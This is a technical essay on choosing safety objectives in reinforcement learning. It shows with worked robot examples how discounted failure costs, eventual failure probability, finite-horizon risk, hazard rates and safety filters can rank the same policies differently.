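Suppose policy A fails in 5% of episodes, always at step 5, and policy B fails in 50% of episodes, always at step 400. A designer who wants the system never to fail should choose A, but minimising the discounted failure value at γ = 0.99 selects B. Better estimates won't resolve this disagreement, because the two choices follow from different objectives.

| Objective to minimise | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
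|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual failure probability | 0.05 | 0.5 | A |
| Discounted failure value, γ = 0.99 | 0.048 | 0.009 | B |
| Discounted failure value, γ = 0.999 | 0.050 | 0.335 | A |
| Probability of failing within 100 steps | 0.05 | 0 | B |
| Probability of failing within 1,000 steps | 0.05 | 0.5 | A |

The discounted costs are 0.05γ^5 for policy A and 0.5γ^400 for policy B. They are equal when γ^395 = 0.1, at γ ≈ 0.994, and A has the lower cost only when γ is larger than that. B is safer for a robot that works for only 100 steps, because the robot stops before the failure at step 400. Over 1,000 steps, B is ten times as likely as A to enter an unsafe state.

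The γ at which the order reverses depends on how far apart the two failure probabilities are. If B failed in 5.1% of episodes instead of 50%, A would have the lower discounted value only above γ = 0.99995. Wrongly choosing B would then do little harm, since it would add one failure per thousand episodes.

### Postponing failure

At γ = 0.99, delaying a failure by 69 steps lowers its discounted cost as much as halving its probability, and delaying it by 229 steps lowers the cost as much as a tenfold reduction in probability. A policy can therefore reduce its discounted cost by delaying failures without preventing any.

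Suppose a robot has a worn cable that will break at step 600 and make it fall unless the cable is repaired. The robot is passing a repair station for the only time. If it stops, it has a 2% chance of falling at the next step but is otherwise permanently safe. The discounted failure value is 0.0198 for stopping and 0.0024 for continuing, so the program continues. The robot is then certain to fall, although stopping would have given it a 98% chance of never falling.

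If the robot could stop for repairs at any time, the program would plan the stop for just before the cable breaks, because discounting gives the 2% risk less weight the later the robot takes it. This delay is harmless as long as the station is available later, but it becomes dangerous when the chance to prevent the failure comes long before the failure.

Massiani and colleagues work out how large a penalty must be to prevent this in a simple case. A robot drives on a shelf, and if it crosses the edge, it falls slowly and breaks when it hits the floor. It loses reward at a rate of 1 on the shelf until it reaches the far end, and gains reward at a rate of 1 while falling. In their example, a cost that lies t units of time ahead has a weight of e^(−t). If the fall takes time T, the penalty for breaking must exceed about

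2e^T − 1

to keep the robot on the shelf. This is 4.4 for a fall of one unit of time, 295 for five and about 44,000 for ten.

They conclude that when one unrecoverable state leads to another, it is better to penalise the first one. In the shelf example, a penalty of 2 for crossing the edge would be enough however long the fall took, because the robot can gain at most 1 by falling and save at most 1 by leaving the shelf. However, the designer must know where the point of no return is, and in a complex system that can be as hard to find as a safe policy.

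### Blackwell optimality

A overtakes B when γ is high enough. If a problem has finitely many states and actions, some γ ranks every policy correctly. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is the best policy for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite problem has such a policy.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof that the order of policies by value stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. The value of a fixed policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either equal for every γ or equal for only finitely many. It is enough to consider policies that always pick the same action in the same state. There are finitely many of these, so their order changes at only finitely many values of γ below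 1, and it is fixed above the last of them.

For γ very close to 1, v falls short of p by a fraction of about m(1 − γ), where m is the average step at which the policy's failures happen. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the lowest eventual failure probability and, among policies with that probability, the latest failures on average. When successes are rewarded instead, ties go to the policy that succeeds earliest on average. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to tasks in which a checker marks the final answer right or wrong, and proves that Blackwell-optimal policies have the highest accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest responses on average.

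It is hard to tell when the discount factor γ is high enough, partly because raising it can turn a correct choice of policy into a wrong one. Suppose policy C fails at step 1 in 4% of episodes and at step 1,000 in another 50%, while policy D fails at step 200 in 30% of episodes. D is less likely to ever fail, with a probability of 0.3 compared with 0.54 for C.

| γ | Discounted value of C | Discounted value of D | Choice |
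|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.036 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | D |
| 0.995 | 0.043 | 0.110 | C |
| 0.9999 | 0.492 | 0.294 | D |

With γ = 0.9, the program picks the right policy, but only because it gives D's failures almost no weight. At 0.995, it counts those failures but still discounts away most of C's late ones. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the ranking of two policies can reverse any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. Their proof uses general rewards, but the same construction works for failure costs, because the difference between two discounted failure values is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are the differences in the chance of failing at each step. A designer who gets the same policy at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 may therefore get a different one at 0.9999.

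Grand-Clément and Petrik also correct a common misreading of Blackwell's result. A policy can be optimal for every γ above some value and still tie with another policy at a particular γ. In one of their examples, an action earns 1 immediately, and no alternative beats it once γ reaches 0.5. But at γ = 0.75 another action is also worth 1, so a program could return that action even though it is worse at every higher γ. They define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the value above which every policy that is optimal at the chosen γ is also Blackwell-optimal. In this example it is 0.75, not 0.5.

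There is a formula for a safe choice of γ, based on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. For a problem with three states, probabilities in thousandths and costs of at most 1, the formula requires 1 − γ to be about 4 × 10⁻¹²². Standard computer arithmetic can't distinguish such a γ from 1. An exact solver could still use it, but the designer would need an exact model. In theory, the solver's running time would grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

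The formula is very cautious, but a tighter one can't remove the problem. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bounds for two-player games, which include ordinary decision processes as the one-player case. It also reviews examples with random transitions where 1/(1 − γ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3) for n states, or about a billion for 90 states.

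The required γ depends on the smallest risks as well as the number of states, so a bound can't be based on the number of states alone. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of failing at the next step and is otherwise permanently safe, while another fails with probability h at each step and is therefore certain to fail eventually. The first policy has the lower discounted value only if γ is above about 1 − h. If h is one in a billion, γ must be within about a billionth of 1, and no ordinary test would reveal a risk that small.

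A high γ also requires more computation. According to *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025), the upper bound on computation for known sampling methods grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 would multiply that bound by a million.

### When every policy eventually fails

The probability of eventual failure is not useful for comparing policies if some risk remains at every step. Suppose one policy has a hazard rate of 0.000001 and another has a hazard rate of 0.001, and neither can reach permanent safety. Both are certain to fail eventually (p = 1), but over 1,000 steps the first fails with probability 0.1% and the second with probability 63%.

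A sensible designer would prefer one of the two policies to the other. But the robot is certain to fail eventually under every policy, so a 5% limit on p would reject both, and minimising p would not favour either one. Adding a penalty on p would be worse. The penalty would be the same for every policy, so a program that also earned reward for speed would take any dangerous shortcut that saved time.

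The discounted value ranks these two policies correctly at every γ. At γ = 0.99, it is 0.0001 for the smaller hazard and 0.09 for the larger one. When failure is certain and γ is very close to 1, v is about 1 − (1 − γ) × E[τ], so minimising v maximises the average time to failure. Postponing failure is the only improvement possible in this case, though it was a defect when the robot could have prevented the failure.

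Often no policy can keep a physical system safe against all disturbances, because motors wear out and a strong enough gust can knock over any walking robot. Massiani and colleagues say that their definition of safety, which requires that the system never fail, isn't suitable in such cases. They suggest limiting the risk of failure instead, and expect that penalising failure would then harm performance.

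Minimising p can also be a poor objective when policies differ in p. A delivery robot that never leaves its dock may have the lowest p. In *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024), a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or a wall. Policies with the lowest possible failure probability often took a long detour around an obstacle. Accepting any policy with a failure probability below 0.05 allowed routes with lower cost in the successful episodes.

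### Alternatives to the probability of ever failing

If the system runs for a fixed time T, the finite-horizon failure probability directly measures the risk the designer cares about. It distinguishes a hazard of 0.000001 from one of 0.001. The policy and the critic need the remaining time as an input, as in Hoshino and Nakahira's method.

One way to learn this probability is with a chain of estimates. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) test this approach for rewards in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. For failures, the target for the i-step estimate is 1 if the next state is unsafe, and otherwise it is the estimate for i − 1 steps from the next state. The zero-step estimate is 0 in any safe state. The chain has no false solutions, but a 1,000-step horizon requires 1,000 linked estimates, even if one network produces them all.

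A fixed-horizon objective also ignores anything that happens after the horizon. For example, the hopping robot in Pardo and colleagues' experiments threw itself forward at the end of each episode. The designer can prevent this by requiring the system to finish in a state it can safely be left in, such as parked or docked.

For a system with no planned end, the designer can measure safety by the **hazard rate** or the **mean time to failure**. Researchers call a walking robot *metastable* if it rarely falls but will fall eventually. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) divides such a robot's states into a mesh and builds a table of transition probabilities, with falling as a state that the robot never leaves. Once the robot settles into its usual gait, its chance of surviving each step is close to the table's second-largest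 eigenvalue, λ₂. The hazard rate, or chance of falling at each step, is then about 1 − λ₂, and the mean time to failure is about 1/(1 − λ₂) steps.

A follow-up, *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2020), compared this estimate with 2,500 simulated runs. The table predicted 110.2 footsteps before a fall, but the robot averaged 85. The standard deviation was 80 footsteps, so the standard error of the average is only about 1.6, and the gap is too large to be chance. A standard deviation this close to the mean is consistent with a nearly constant hazard. According to the paper, the method should be more accurate for more stable robots, which also take more computation to simulate.

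The mean time to failure is misleading when the hazard changes over time. Suppose one policy fails at step 10 in 40% of episodes and at step 10,000 in the rest, while another always fails at step 5,000. The first policy has the higher mean, 6,004 steps compared with 5,000, but it fails in 40% of 1,000-step missions and the second never fails in them. The mean is also infinite for any policy with a chance of staying safe forever. A and B both have such a chance, so the mean can't rank them.

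**Long-run average cost** is the cost per step over an unlimited run. It is useful when someone restarts the system after each failure, as in a warehouse where a worker rights a fallen robot. With immediate restarts, policies with per-step hazards of 0.000001 and 0.001 have average costs of one failure per million steps and one per thousand. Without restarts, the result depends on how the designer assigns the cost of failure. A single cost of 1 at the first failure averages to zero for every policy, while a cost of 1 at every step after it averages to p, the probability of ever failing, which is 1 for both policies.

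Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the average cost can jump after a tiny change in the policy, which makes it hard to improve a policy gradually. For the robot that is equally likely to fail or get home, the version of the average that equals p, the probability of ever failing, is 0.5. If the policy left home with probability one in a million at each step, the average would jump to 1. The Bellman equation for average cost may also have several solutions. Many learning methods avoid these problems by assuming, for example, that the system can get from any state to any other, which is false if failure is permanent.

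**Zero risk with a safety filter.** When even a rare failure is unacceptable, the designer can require a failure probability of zero. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, start from the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the system safe forever. Their ideal filter replaces an action only if that action could take the system out of this set.

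A policy trained with this filter can provably do as well as the best policy that never fails. The filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the learner can still choose any safe policy. The filtered environment is an ordinary decision process, so standard algorithms still converge. The discount applies to the reward but not to the safety requirement. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, there were no violations during training, and the final policies performed as well as or better than those trained without a filter.

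The theorem assumes that the ideal filter exists and that every episode starts inside the safe set. An action counts as safe only if every possible outcome stays in the set, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving it rules the action out. If disturbances have no upper limit, the safe set may be empty. With a learned or approximate filter, the designer again has to measure a failure probability.

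Discounted cost is the right objective if the task really ends at random, with the same probability 1 − γ at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) sets a tolerated failure probability in a discounted problem and shows that this is equivalent to a limit on discounted cost. Such a limit covers only failures that happen before the random end.

The average length of the task isn't enough to justify a discount. With γ = 0.998, the task ends at random after about 500 steps on average, and policy B has a discounted value of 0.22. But if every task lasts exactly 500 steps, B fails in half of them.

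### Separate discounts for reward and safety

The designer can discount failures differently from reward. Li and colleagues use one discount factor for reward and another for safety, and Wachi and colleagues also keep the two separate in their survey. The drawback is that the program then needs separate critics for reward and cost. Wachi and colleagues note that when the two factors are equal, a weighted sum of reward and cost has a single value function.

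The shelf robot shows why it is awkward for the task and failures to share a discount. For a fall that takes one unit of time, the necessary penalty is 59 with a discount horizon of 0.2 units and 4.4 with a horizon of 1. As the horizon grows beyond 1, the penalty rises again, towards 6, because the robot also gives more weight to the cost of staying on the shelf. With separate discounts, the designer could look further ahead for failures without changing how the robot values its task.

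The discount used to train a critic can also differ from the one in the objective. Zhang and colleagues trained policies to maximize undiscounted total reward on six simulated robot tasks of up to 1,000 steps. Critics with a discount factor below 1 always gave the best results, and removing the discount usually made performance worse. Discounting reduces noise, but that explains only part of its benefit. When they gave an undiscounted critic extra data that should have reduced noise, performance fell sharply in four of the six tasks. They argue that a long horizon makes it harder for the network to learn useful internal features.

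These experiments measured reward, not failures, but an undiscounted safety critic could well have the same difficulty. A discounted critic may therefore be reasonable for training, provided the designer chooses between the finished policies by an undiscounted measure.

### Comparing the objectives

| Objective | What it measures | When it fits | Main cost of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual failure probability | Chance of ever failing | Use has no end, and permanent safety is possible | Ruling out false solutions |
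| Finite-horizon failure probability | Chance of failing within T steps | The mission has a stated length | Remaining time as an input, with no discount to steady the learning |
| Hazard rate or mean time to failure | How quickly failures come | Use has no planned end, and some risk always remains | Many observed failures or a model of the system |
| Long-run average cost | Failures per step | Someone restarts the system after each failure | Sudden jumps and several possible solutions |
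| Zero risk with a filter | Whether failure is possible at all | Disturbances are limited and a safe set exists | Finding the safe set |
| Discounted failure value | Chance of failing before a random end | The task ends with probability 1 − γ at every step | Lowest, since standard critics work |

Suppose an inspection robot runs missions of exactly 1,000 steps, after which a technician collects it. The operator accepts failure in at most 2% of missions and has three policies to choose from.

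| Policy | Eventual failure probability | Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | Failure within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at step 5 in 5% of missions | 0.05 | 0.048 | 5% |
| Constant hazard of 0.00001 | 1 | 0.001 | 1% |
| Fails at step 900 in 20% of missions | 0.2 | 0.00002 | 20% |

Each objective selects a different policy. The operator should use the finite-horizon probability, which selects the constant-hazard policy, the only one within the 2% limit. A discount factor of 0.999, for which 1/(1 − γ) equals the mission length, would also select this policy. But it would give the policy that fails at step 900 a value of 0.08, so an operator with a 10% limit would wrongly accept a policy that fails in 20% of missions.

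To train such a policy, the designer could keep γ = 0.99 for the reward and give an undiscounted safety critic the number of steps left. A mission should count as successful only if the robot is standing still when the technician arrives. The operator can then test the finished policy on full-length missions. If 10 of 1,000 missions fail, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 1.7%, which meets the limit.

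The answer changes if the 2% limit applies to the robot's whole working life. Over 100 missions, or 100,000 steps, the policy with the constant hazard fails with probability 63%. Meeting the limit over that period would require a hazard of about 0.0000002 per step, fifty times lower than the best of the three policies achieves.
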